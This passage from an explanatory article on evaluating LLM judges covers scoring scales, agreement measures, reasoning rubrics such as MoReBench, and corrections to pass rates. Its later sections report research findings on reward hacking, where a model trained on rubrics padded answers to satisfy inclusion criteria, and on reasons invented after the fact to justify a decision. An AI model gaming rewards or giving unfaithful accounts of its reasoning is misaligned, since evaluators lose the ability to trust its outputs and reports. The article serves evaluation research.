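| MT-Bench | Quality of chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
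| All 150 items | | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the 0–5 scale gives the best agreement overall and the 0–10 scale the worst. However, 0–5 beat 0–100 by only 0.013, which could easily be chance with 150 items. The poor result for 0–10 came mostly from the male students, whose agreement with the judges fell from 0.839 on 0–5 to 0.751 on 0–10. The female students' agreement with the judges fell from 0.831 to 0.805. The men also agreed less with one another on 0–10, while agreement among the women barely changed. One or two people who used that scale unusually might account for much of the difference.

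Raters could also use fractions on every scale, so they could give 3.7 out of 5 just as they could give 74 out of 100. The study therefore compares numeric ranges and does not show that a scale with five or six fixed options works better than one with a hundred.

The task affected agreement much more than the scale did. Agreement was above 0.83 on sentence similarity, toxicity and moral dilemmas, but no higher than 0.58 on the other three benchmarks. Part of this gap reflects how much the items varied. On MT-Bench with the 0–5 scale, the students' and judges' averages differed by 8.5% of the scale's range, compared with 10.2% on STS-B. The ICC was still far lower on MT-Bench, probably because the answers varied little in quality.

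The judges disagreed more about open-ended quality than the students did. On the 0–5 scale, the reliability of the judges' average was 0.63 on MT-Bench and 0.57 on SummEval, compared with 0.90 and 0.93 for the students' average. Part of this gap arises because there were twelve students and only six judges, but by the Spearman-Brown formula six students would still have reached about 0.82 and 0.87.

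Changing the scale also changed individual judges' scores on these tasks. After conversion to a common range, each judge's ICC across the three scales averaged about 0.95 on ToxiGen and MoralChoice but only 0.74 on MT-Bench, where Mistral's was 0.48. The judges ran at a temperature of 1, so some of these differences would have appeared even if the scale had stayed the same.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that LLM judges came slightly closer to the human average when they used a finer scale. Between 10 and 15 people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7. Judges that used whole numbers from 1 to 7 differed from the human average by 0.41 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity. Judges that used a 0–100 scale differed by 0.33 and 0.54 after their scores were converted to the 1–7 range.

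The advantage of a 0–100 scale may reflect rounding more than better judgment. An average of ten ratings usually falls between whole numbers, so even a judge with an exact estimate would be off by about 0.25 points after rounding. If people give fractional scores too, as in the study by Li and colleagues, the 0–100 scale loses this advantage.

The best judge also changed with the scale. For sentiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three of the ten models on both seven-point scales, but between eighth and tenth on the 0–100 scale. There is little evidence that any one scale is best, so it makes sense to validate a judge on the scale it will use.

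### Where judges place their scores

A scale with many levels helps only if the judge uses them. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half points. It gave all 15 essays in the set shared by several graders either 3.5 or 7.5, so the scale worked like a pass-or-fail scale. On mathematical solutions scored from 1 to 10, *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that Qwen models put most of their scores near 10, while OpenAI's open-weight models used much of the range.

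Rao and Callison-Burch built the CHARM-100 dataset to test this kind of problem in Autorubric, their scoring framework. It contains 100 short chatbot conversations, and its rubric has one yes-or-no criterion, one with unordered categories, and four ordinal criteria with four levels each. Gemini 3 Flash judged all the conversations. The table shows how often it matched the reference labels on the ordinal criteria. The last column shows how often a judge that gave every reply the same middle level would be within one level of the reference label.

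| Criterion | Exact match | Within one level | Same middle level every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 58% | 93% | 91% |
| Satisfaction | 42% | 85% | 81% |
| Specificity | 40% | 86% | 84% |
| Helpfulness | 38% | 85% | 81% |

A language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels, so these figures measure whether the judge recovered the quality that the model had been asked to write into each reply, not whether the judge agreed with people. A second annotation of 50 conversations matched the original labels imperfectly, with weighted kappas from 0.57 for specificity to 0.87 for naturalness.

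Rao and Callison-Burch describe the judge's labels as clustering at the ends of the scale. Most of the clustering is at the top, as the counts for satisfaction show:

| | Very dissatisfied | Somewhat dissatisfied | Somewhat satisfied | Very satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 20 | 33 | 28 | 19 |
| Judge's labels | 19 | 12 | 8 | 61 |

The judge labeled none of the 28 "somewhat satisfied" replies correctly and raised 27 of them to "very satisfied". With the levels scored as 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, average satisfaction was 0.49 under the reference labels but 0.70 under the judge's. The other three criteria show the same pattern.

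A separate option for cases outside the scale did not work perfectly either. When rating specificity, the judge could answer "not applicable", for example if a philosophical question did not call for concrete advice. The judge gave this answer for 16 conversations and it was the reference label for 9, but only 6 conversations were in both groups.

Other judges avoid the ends of the scale. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had models score patients' clock drawings, a common test for cognitive impairment, from 0 (unrecognizable) to 5 (accurate). GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 22 of the 100 drawings that deserved one, and a 4 to 60 of them. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0. Adding thirty example drawings to the prompt raised its accuracy on the best drawings from 22% to 52%, but on the worst only from 35% to 41%.

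Judges can also be consistently too strict. Rao and Callison-Burch compared judges on human-rated datasets and found that the three LLM judges and the decision model Jev gave lower scores than people on average in six of seven sets with ordinal labels. On learner essays, people put 36% of ratings in the top two of five levels, while none of these judges put more than about 4% there. No general correction would fix leniency, strictness and avoidance of the extremes, so the evaluator has to compare the distribution of labels for each judge and task.

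### Exact agreement and agreement within one level

Exact agreement penalizes a 4 in place of a 5 as much as a 1 in place of a 5. Agreement within one level counts near misses as correct, but on a short scale that includes almost every answer. On a scale of fail, partial and pass, a judge that always answers "partial" is within one level every time. The next table assumes that the reference labels are spread evenly over the levels.

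| Levels | Random answers within one level | Same middle level every time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 100% |
| 4 | 63% | 75% |
| 5 | 52% | 60% |
| 7 | 39% | 43% |
| 10 | 28% | 30% |

Two raters who pick uniformly at random from k levels will be within one level of each other with probability (3k − 2) / k². With few levels, a high percentage therefore means little. DRIP-R's annotators reached 72% on a five-point scale, where random answers would reach 52%. In CHARM-100, the judge's 85% to 93% is only 2 to 4 percentage points higher than the result of giving every reply the same middle level.

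The judge did learn something from reading the replies, which a measure that weights errors by their size can show. *Beyond correlation* (2024) recommends such measures for ordinal labels. One of them is quadratic-weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

The gap is the number of levels between the judge's label and the reference label. For satisfaction, the squared gap averaged 1.03, compared with 2.93 if the judge's labels were randomly paired with the reference labels. Kappa is therefore 1 − 1.03 / 2.93, or 0.65. A judge that always gave the same label would get zero. But you can't tell from this kappa that the judge had almost stopped using one of the levels.

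Agreement within one level is more informative when the scale is longer and the labels are well spread, provided that a one-level error has little practical effect. The clock drawings meet the first two conditions, because they have six levels with about 100 drawings at each. A judge that always gave the same middle score would be within one level on only half of them, so GPT-5's 92% reflects real skill.

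A scoring error changes the result of a screening only if it moves the score across the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues warn that errors at the extremes matter most in the clinic, but under their cutoff a score of 3 or below indicates impairment, so giving a 4 instead of a 5, or a 1 instead of a 0, makes no difference to the result. The newer GPT-5.4 was within one level on 89% of drawings, almost as many as GPT-5, but it correctly cleared only 45% of the unimpaired drawings, compared with 81% for GPT-5. An evaluator who will apply a pass mark should therefore measure agreement on which side of the mark each item falls.

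Exact agreement also needs a baseline. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot replies, giving every reply the same level would match 60% of the human labels, while the three LLM judges matched 39% to 55%. Exact agreement can also depend on how the human averages are rounded. On the learner essays, almost half of those averages fell halfway between two levels. On average, Perplexity's Decider appeared to score 0.46 levels too low when Rao and Callison-Burch rounded them up, but almost exactly right when they rounded them down. Comparing the judge with the unrounded averages avoids this arbitrary choice.

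### How much "partial" is worth

To calculate a mean, the evaluator has to give each level a number. If pass is 1 and fail is 0, the evaluator still has to choose a value for "partial", and that choice can determine which system gets the higher mean.

| | Fail | Partial | Pass | Mean if partial = 0.5 | Mean if partial = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| System B | 20 | 65 | 15 | 0.475 | 0.540 |

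A leads in the first case and B in the second, although the verdicts are the same. If "partial" is worth v, B's mean is 0.15 + 0.65v, which equals A's 0.5 when v is about 0.54.

More items from the same systems would not settle which is better, because the systems make different kinds of errors. A gets half its replies entirely right and half entirely wrong, while B rarely fails but seldom gets a reply fully right. A shop may prefer B if its staff can quickly correct partial replies, or A if it sends replies straight to customers.

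Sometimes the choice of numbers cannot reverse the order. Number the levels from 0 upward, let vₖ be the value of level k, and let Sₖ be the share of a system's replies at level k or above. The mean can then be written as:

mean = v₀ + Σ (vₖ − vₖ₋₁) Sₖ

If the values increase from each level to the next, every difference in parentheses is positive. So if one system's share at or above every level is at least as large as another's, its mean is at least as high for any such values. If each system has the larger share at or above some level, the evaluator can give either one the higher mean by putting most of the increase in value at a level where that system leads.

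System A has more passes than system B (50% against 15%), but B has more replies that are at least partial (80% against 50%). Which system scores higher therefore depends on v, the credit given for a partial. Now suppose system C has 15 fails, 30 partials and 55 passes. Its replies are at least partial 85% of the time and passes 55% of the time. Both figures are higher than those of A and B, so C scores higher than both for every value of v between 0 and 1.

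Many evaluations don't check this. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) shows that averaging ordinal ratings can reverse the true preference between two systems. It cites an earlier survey in which 31 of 38 papers that used such scales treated the steps between levels as equal, and only one justified doing so. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) notes that some researchers defend averaging because the usual statistical methods are fairly robust. Their defense seems reasonable when one system leads at every level, but it doesn't help with A and B. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) instead uses an item response model to estimate the spacing between levels from the ratings.

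If the practical value of a partial reply is known, the evaluator should use that value and fix it before seeing the results. Otherwise, the break-even point is more useful than either mean. If readers know that A leads only when "partial" is worth less than 0.54, they can apply their own view of what a partial reply is worth.

If a middle label has mixed meanings, no numeric value assigned to it can fix the problem. Suppose 20 of B's 65 partials are refusals that pass under one definition of "unused" and fail under the other. If "partial" is worth 0.5, B's mean is 0.575 under the first definition and 0.375 under the second. Whether B scores above or below A therefore depends on the shop's policy, and the recorded mean of 0.475 matches neither definition.

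### What to report beside the mean

Suppose ten people rate two replies from 1 to 5:

| | Ratings | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Reply 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

All the raters find reply 1 mediocre, but none think that of reply 2. The median does not separate the two replies either. An agent that refuses to refund the headphones might well get ratings like reply 2's if half the raters think "unused" means never worn.

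Publishing the number of ratings at each level would distinguish these two replies, but totals for a whole test set do not show whether raters disagreed about individual replies. For example, one system might have 50 replies that everyone rates 1 and 50 that everyone rates 5, while another has 100 replies that each split the raters evenly between 1 and 5. Both systems have the same mean and the same counts. The first system is good half the time, whereas raters disagree about every reply from the second, and a clearer policy might change its score substantially.

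An evaluator who reports a mean from ordinal labels should therefore also publish:

- the share of ratings at each level, and the number assigned to each level
- the typical spread of ratings within an item, such as the average standard deviation
- the number of items that raters could not assess, and the number whose verdict depends on the policy
- the share of items on each side of the pass mark, if there is one

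Measuring the spread within items requires ratings from several people, not repeated runs of one judge. If collecting them for every item costs too much, a random sample of items is enough to estimate the average spread.

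## Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

When a refund and a refusal are both defensible, an evaluator can score how the agent reached its decision instead of which decision it made. The judge then checks whether the agent noticed the relevant considerations, stated its assumptions and used them to support its conclusion. DRIP-R, the benchmark of ambiguous returns, does some of this by rating agents' reasoning separately from their compliance.

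Scoring the reasoning is different from asking the judge to explain its own verdict. Under a reasoning rubric, opposite decisions can both score well. A judge that explains itself still has to pick one verdict on the headphones, and the other verdict can still be reasonable even if the explanation is fluent.

### A reasoning rubric for the headphones

Suppose the agent knows that the customer wore the headphones once and has a photograph of clean ear pads. It could send one of these replies:

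- **Reasoned refusal.** The agent cites the clause on unused items and explains that "unused" could mean never worn or free of visible wear. It adopts the stricter meaning because the shop can't resell worn ear pads as new. The pads look clean, but the customer has worn the headphones, so they don't qualify.
- **Reasoned refund.** The agent cites the same clause and the same two meanings, but adopts the looser one because nobody can judge headphones without trying them. The photograph shows no wear, so the headphones qualify, and the agent explains how to send them back.
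- **Bare refusal.** The agent replies that the policy covers only unused items, so the shop can't refund these.

The rubric below gives positive weights to criteria a reply should meet and negative weights to faults it should avoid. A reply earns an item's weight by meeting the criterion or avoiding the fault, and its score is the share of the total weight it earns.

| Criterion | Weight | Reasoned refusal | Reasoned refund | Bare refusal |
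|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the clause on unused items | +2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notices that "unused" has two plausible meanings | +3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adopts one meaning and gives a reason | +3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Considers both the single use and the photograph | +2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reaches a decision that follows from that meaning and the facts | +3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tells the customer what to do next | +1 | No | Yes | No |
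| Cites a rule that is not in the policy | −3 | No | No | No |
| **Score** | | 16/17 = 94% | 17/17 = 100% | 5/17 = 29% |

The bare refusal makes the same decision as the reasoned one but scores 65 points lower. That may be unfair if the customer only wants a short answer. In that case, the shop could have the agent log its reasoning, and the log could be scored instead of the reply.

The rubric also assumes that both decisions are acceptable. If the policy defined "unused" as never worn, a well-argued refund would still break the policy. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a study in which models covered over two-thirds of the items on experts' checklists, but the best model scored only 33.4 out of 100 on the tasks. If an item has a correct verdict, scoring the verdict and the reasoning separately is safer. *Evaluating the Robustness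 of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) does this to catch correct verdicts that rest on poor reasoning.

### How MoReBench scores moral reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to 1,000 moral dilemmas. In 59% of them an AI advises a person, and in the rest it has to decide for itself. In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to continue to the summit for medical research, although the strongest climber shows early signs of altitude sickness.

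The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, who wrote 23,018 criteria. Each dilemma has between 20 and 49 criteria. Their weights range from +3 for critically important to −3 for critically detrimental, and fewer than one in ten is negative. In the expedition dilemma, an answer gets 3 points for considering that illness in the strongest climber could signal danger for the others, and another 3 for stating a clear conclusion, whichever one it is. It loses 3 points for recommending that the team leave the sick climber behind.

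Each criterion belongs to one of five dimensions. The last two columns of the table show the average share of criteria that 14 reasoning models satisfied on the 500 public dilemmas. "Thinking" is the text a reasoning model produces before its final answer.

| Dimension | What the criteria check | Share of criteria | Thinking | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Notices relevant considerations and states assumptions | 39% | 53% | 69% |
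| Clear process | Reasons in systematic, well-supported steps | 13% | 54% | 72% |
| Logical process | Explains how the considerations weigh against one another | 24% | 48% | 65% |
| Helpful outcome | Clarifies the options and their consequences | 16% | 50% | 73% |
| Harmless outcome | Avoids illegal or harmful advice | 8% | 81% | 85% |

Experts had instructions to write criteria that most good answers would meet, not ones tied to a single line of argument. A second expert then reviewed each rubric, adding missing criteria, splitting those that tested two things, merging duplicates and questioning weights. Reviewers also removed claims that many moral philosophers would reject. If a rubric favored one decision, they considered whether it gave credit for arguments on the other side. The research team then checked the revised rubrics.

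To choose a judge, the researchers collected answers to 100 dilemmas from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. Two experts independently marked whether each answer met each criterion, and the researchers picked one expert's marks at random as the 7,176 gold labels. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Each judge's result was its lowest score across the three answering models and the two kinds of dilemma, so a bias toward any one of them would lower the judge's result. GPT-5 scored highest, at 77.5. The open-weight model GPT-oss-120b scored 76.3 at about an eightieth of the cost, so the researchers used it.

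The other expert scored only 72.9 on this measure, lower than nearly every judge. Chiu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.75 between the two experts and call it excellent. But the experts' overall macro-F1 was 74.9, which implies a kappa of about 0.5 for two raters giving yes-or-no labels. Breaking a moral judgment into narrow criteria evidently still leaves considerable room for disagreement about whether an answer meets them.

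The models' thinking scored 55 out of 100 on average, and their final answers scored 72. Models usually avoided harmful advice but were weakest at explaining how competing considerations weigh against one another. They earn part of the harmlessness score automatically, because even a blank answer avoids every fault and would score about 10 overall under the dataset's weights.

Small models often beat larger ones from the same developer, and scores on thinking had no clear relation to scores on benchmarks of mathematics, coding or user preference. But thinking scores are hard to compare because developers of closed models usually release only summaries of the thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36 on its thinking and 74 on its final answers.

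### Whether the rubrics or the models explain the low scores

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that these results understate what models can do. They had 13 models write their own rubrics for the 500 public dilemmas, following the experts' instructions, and ran a more detailed comparison on 100 of those dilemmas. Rubrics by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84% to 89% of the experts' criteria by weight, whereas the same models' answers scored 68 to 72. Zhu and Lazar infer that models can identify the relevant considerations but don't include them all in one answer.

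The coverage test may be too easy. Four additional small models covered 81% to 86% of the experts' criteria, although their answers scored below 60, and the old Mistral 7B covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge counted a criterion as covered if anything in the model's list made the same underlying point, so a list of general points could match many criteria. A good control would match the experts' criteria against a model's rubric for a different dilemma. When Zhu and Lazar compared the wording numerically across all 500 dilemmas, 47% of the experts' distinct points had no close counterpart, though this method can miss matches when the same point is phrased differently.

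The models also raised more than twice as many unique points, meaning points the other side had left out, as the experts did. Most of the difference came from criteria about framing and practical judgment, such as taking concrete steps or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The experts raised slightly more unique points about consequences, harms and benefits (917 to 878).

The most direct evidence about the low scores comes from rewriting the rubrics. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 public criteria against the original instruction to avoid criteria that depend on a single line of argument, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposed changes. Together they rewrote 44% of the criteria. One had required an answer to say that habitually ignoring a therapist's advice sets a bad precedent. The new version required the answer to address the significance of the therapist's recommendation and why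 the person was hesitant about medication.

The average score of the 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Nearly all of the gain came from the rewritten criteria, on which three leading models went from 58.5 to 96.3. Their scores on the unchanged criteria stayed at about 87.

Zhu and Lazar conclude that the wording and coverage of the rubrics explain much of the models' apparent weakness. That seems right about the level of the scores, but the higher scores under the new criteria are weak evidence of good reasoning, because almost any competent answer meets those criteria. Even the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, against 89.9 for GPT-5.4. The 44% figure depends on a strict reviewer. In a sample of the experts' criteria, GPT-5.4 and two other models unanimously labelled only 24% too specific.

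Zhu and Lazar add that a score of 60 can't be judged good or bad without scores from people doing the same task. Chiu and colleagues had collected a similar comparison. They asked experts to write arguments of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas, at the level of a trained philosopher, and these averaged 53 to 55. If the scale is the same as for the models, the experts scored below the final answers of all 14 models. But the formula printed in the paper runs from −1 to 1, and if the experts were scored that way, the equivalent would be about 77, level with the best models. Either way, philosophers writing at their best missed much of what other philosophers' rubrics required, which is good evidence that the rubrics are demanding.

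*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) finds that results depend similarly on the criteria in a different task. A judge given six handwritten checks passed 96% to 98% of correct reports, whether it applied them as a checklist, a paragraph or a set of five-point scales. No judge model passed more than about 4% of correct reports when using a generated checklist.

### Length, hidden conclusions and reasons invented afterward

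A checklist mostly rewards an answer for including things, so a longer answer has more chances to score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined 12,956 rubric items and found that 90% of their weight rewards including something. After training on such rubrics, a model satisfied 43% of those criteria, up from 28%, but on criteria about correctness and things to avoid, it fell from 52% to 50%. The same could happen with moral reasoning, because *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) already uses MoReBench's criteria as a training reward.

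Chiu and colleagues respond to the length problem with a second score, which is the ordinary score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average length in characters. This overcorrects for length. Claude Sonnet 4's final answers had the lowest ordinary score of the 14 models but the highest adjusted score, because they were the shortest. A model that answered every dilemma with one irrelevant sentence of 100 characters would earn about 10 points for avoiding faults, and the adjustment would raise that to about 100, while the best adjusted score for any real model was 40. Setting a length limit for every system seems fairer.

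*Position* (2026), a critique of moral evaluations, also objects that mentioning a consideration is not the same as using it. An agent could list both meanings of "unused" and then refuse the refund without choosing between them. The headphones rubric would give it 3 points for noticing the ambiguity but withhold the 6 points for adopting a meaning and arguing from it. Putting more weight on how an agent uses considerations reduces what it can score by listing them, although a judge will find use harder to check than mentions.

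Experts can also write their own conclusions into the criteria. The MoReBench instructions allowed this in some cases, particularly where the AI acts for itself. Of the experts, 83% came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. To test for bias, the researchers had a second group of experts argue for the opposite conclusion in each of the 30 dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, and the difference was not statistically significant.

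This offers only limited reassurance, because the researchers assigned the first group's conclusions at random. If one rubric favored acting and another favored waiting, the advantages would tend to cancel out. The average size of the gap within each dilemma, regardless of which side it favored, would be a better measure. Chiu and colleagues also found no significant correlation between models' value priorities and their scores, but with 14 models they could have detected only a strong one.

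Evaluators can avoid some of this problem by naming the moral theory behind each score, so that readers know which standard was applied. For each of 150 further examples, experts wrote criteria for one specified theory, and the models received its definition. The models' thinking scored 66 on Kantian ethics and 65 on utilitarianism, but only 57 on contractarianism, which bases morality on bargains between self-interested people.

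Finally, a model may make a decision and then give reasons that played no part in it. Chiu and colleagues tested this by replacing three models' thinking with arguments written by experts. The models changed their decision 81% to 92% of the time when the argument supported the opposite action, compared with 1% to 10% when it supported the action they had already chosen.

Chiu and colleagues take this to mean that the thinking is probably faithful. It shows that models follow reasoning they are given, but the reasoning they produce themselves could still be a justification for a choice they would have made anyway. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.47 between models' adjusted scores for thinking and for final answers. That result was not significant (p = 0.08), and a correlation between quality scores would not show that the thinking caused the answers.

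The agent's stated reasons may be enough for a shop that wants to know whether it can defend a refusal to the customer. To predict the agent's next decision, the shop should change the facts of the case and check whether the decision changes. An agent that paid a refund because the ear pads were clean should decide differently when the photograph shows scratches.

### Asking the judge to explain or to think longer

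Rao and Callison-Burch describe the explanations that judges give in Autorubric as post-hoc rationalizations that don't replace human review. They can still help with ambiguous items. If a judge explains that the headphones can't be "unused" because the customer wore them, the evaluator learns that the stated verdict depends on the stricter meaning of "unused".

Judges might also reach more accurate verdicts if they reason first. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* compared small Qwen 3 models with and without thinking on RewardBench, where each pair of responses has a designated winner. Thinking raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points and used less than twice the computation. Adding worked examples to a non-thinking judge's prompt raised accuracy only modestly and used more than eight times the computation.

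The judge tests for MoReBench give a more mixed picture. The table shows overall macro-F1 against the expert's marks.

| Judge | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.0 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 74.2 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 76.5 | 76.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.2 | 75.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.7 | 74.4 |

Reasoning helped the smallest model most and made three of the seven judges slightly worse. One likely explanation is that the experts agreed with each other only moderately, so more reasoning cannot bring a judge much closer to one expert's marks.

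Seeing the target system's reasoning can mislead the judge. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) found that weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning. Strong judges made some use of the reasoning as evidence, but convincing errors misled them too. A reasoning rubric therefore needs a capable judge, even if each criterion looks simple.

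More elaborate grading procedures have a poor record. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared five ways of having a model grade open-ended work on a numeric scale:

- **Single rubric:** one prompt contains the task, the scale and the response.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail, with examples and a required justification.
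- **List of items:** the judge checks each required element in a separate call, and the evaluator adds up the results.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits a broad rubric into weighted subcriteria.
- **Prompt optimization:** a program called DSPy adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on synthetic examples.

Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, graded student essays, responses to harmful requests, answers about biology techniques, and logs of agents ordering DNA. Experts or trained annotators had already graded every item. The table gives the average gap between the judge's score and the human score across the five models, as a percentage of the scale.

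| Material | Single rubric | Metaprompting | List of items | Decomposition | Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 12.9 | 13.5 | – | 15.6 | 25.8 |
| Harmful requests | 11.9 | 45.4 | – | 25.7 | 20.5 |
| Biology answers | 16.8 | 18.2 | 14.6 | – | 21.5 |
| DNA orders | 5.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 | – | 19.0 |

Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. On essays, GPT-4.1 with a single rubric was also about 3 points closer to the experts than three nonexpert graders were. The list of items did better on biology answers, mainly because it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26% to 16%. Weaker judges may therefore benefit from scoring one element at a time.

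Some of the bad results seem to come from faulty prompts. After optimization, four models had the same 18.8% error on the DNA orders, which suggests that they gave nearly every log the same score. The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of explanations or longer reasoning. Metaprompting added a justification along with several other changes, and the researchers left out reasoning models because of their cost, delay and variability.

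Other work favors splitting rubrics up. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* reports that CheckEval, a method that replaces broad ratings with yes-or-no questions, raised average agreement across 12 judge models by 0.45. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) finds that judges tend to give similar scores on every dimension, even when a response is weaker on some, and that scoring each dimension separately reduces this. These findings can be consistent with RAND's, because judges may agree more with one another without agreeing more with the experts. RAND's subcriteria also came from a model, whereas experts wrote the criteria in MoReBench.

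For the headphones rubric, an evaluator could have people mark a sample of replies, then run the judge on the same replies with all seven criteria in one prompt and again with a separate prompt for each criterion. The sample should include careful arguments for both decisions, because otherwise a judge biased toward refusals could look accurate. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that generates further stress tests for a given judge and rubric.

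## Combining verdicts into one aggregate score

Suppose a shop's agent sends 100 replies to customers who want to return something. Anyone who knows the shop's policy would pass 70 of the replies and fail 10. In the other 20, the agent refuses to refund headphones that the customer tried once and that show no wear, and 60% of people would pass each refusal. The agent's pass rate depends on whose reading of "unused" counts:

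| Whose reading counts | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| The majority of people | 90% |
| One person, picked at random for each reply | 82% |
| Only verdicts that nobody disputes count as passes | 70% |
| The shop, if "unused" means never worn | 90% |
| The shop, if "unused" means free of visible wear | 70% |

A pass rate estimates θ, the share of outputs that truly pass (in statistical terms, the estimand). Whether the 20 disputed refusals truly pass depends on whose reading counts, so θ has no single value until someone specifies that. A larger test set or a better judge would give a more precise estimate for any row of the table, but neither would help decide which row to use.

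Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assume that people either agree on every item or settle disagreements by a rule fixed in advance. Deriving a formula requires some assumption of this kind, but the rule determines what the formula estimates.

### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Even if everyone agrees about every item, the judge will make mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of passing outputs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of failing outputs that it fails. The pass rate that the evaluator observes, p, combines correct passes with mistaken ones:

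p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives:

p = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 passes 70% of an agent's replies. The corrected pass rate is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.75, or about 67%. To check this, suppose 200 of 300 replies deserve to pass. The judge passes 190 of those and 20 of the 100 bad ones, for a total of 210, or 70%.

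This judge would give 95% to an agent that never made a mistake and 20% to one that always did. Its observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 80% and too low when it is above. It therefore makes the gap between a weak agent and a strong one look smaller than it is.

In practice, evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set. Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty from that sample in the variance of the corrected rate:

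Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²

Here s₁ is the sensitivity, s₀ is the specificity, n is the number of test items, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of calibration items that people marked as passing and failing. With 800 test items and 100 calibration items of each kind, the 95% interval for the example is about 60% to 74%, including a small-sample adjustment that the paper recommends. The usual margin of error around the raw 70% would give a range of only 67% to 73%.

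Even if the judge scored an unlimited number of items, the interval would still be about 11 points wide because there are only 200 human labels. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, checking which of the judge's two error rates adds more uncertainty, and collecting more of the labels used to estimate that rate.

### When the correction misleads

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined when evaluators can trust such corrections. A lot depends on the denominator, known as Youden's J:

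J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs equally often. In the example above it is 0.75, so a 10-point rise in the true pass rate raises the observed rate by only 7.5 points. Dividing by J corrects for this but also magnifies any error in the inputs. If J were 0.1, a 1-point error in the observed rate would become a 10-point error in the corrected rate.

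Comparing two systems is riskier. It is tempting to measure the judge's error rates on one system's outputs and apply them to both, since this halves the labeling. The corrected difference is then:

θ_A − θ_B = (p_A − p_B) / J

As long as J is positive, this correction widens the gap between the systems but never changes which one is ahead. If the judge ranks the systems wrongly because it makes different errors on each, the correction makes the wrong ranking look more convincing.

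Fiedler found a clear case with biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and the judge, Mistral Large, read their reasoning with the final answer removed. A third of the questions served as the calibration set, and the table shows percent accuracy on the rest. The corrected figures are medians over many resamples, so the differences may not match exactly.

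| Estimate | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6 | 71.8 | +4.8 | |
| Judge's raw verdicts | 69.9 | 82.6 | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4 | 57.7 | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 57.5 | 57.7 | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | 80.7 | 65.8 | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

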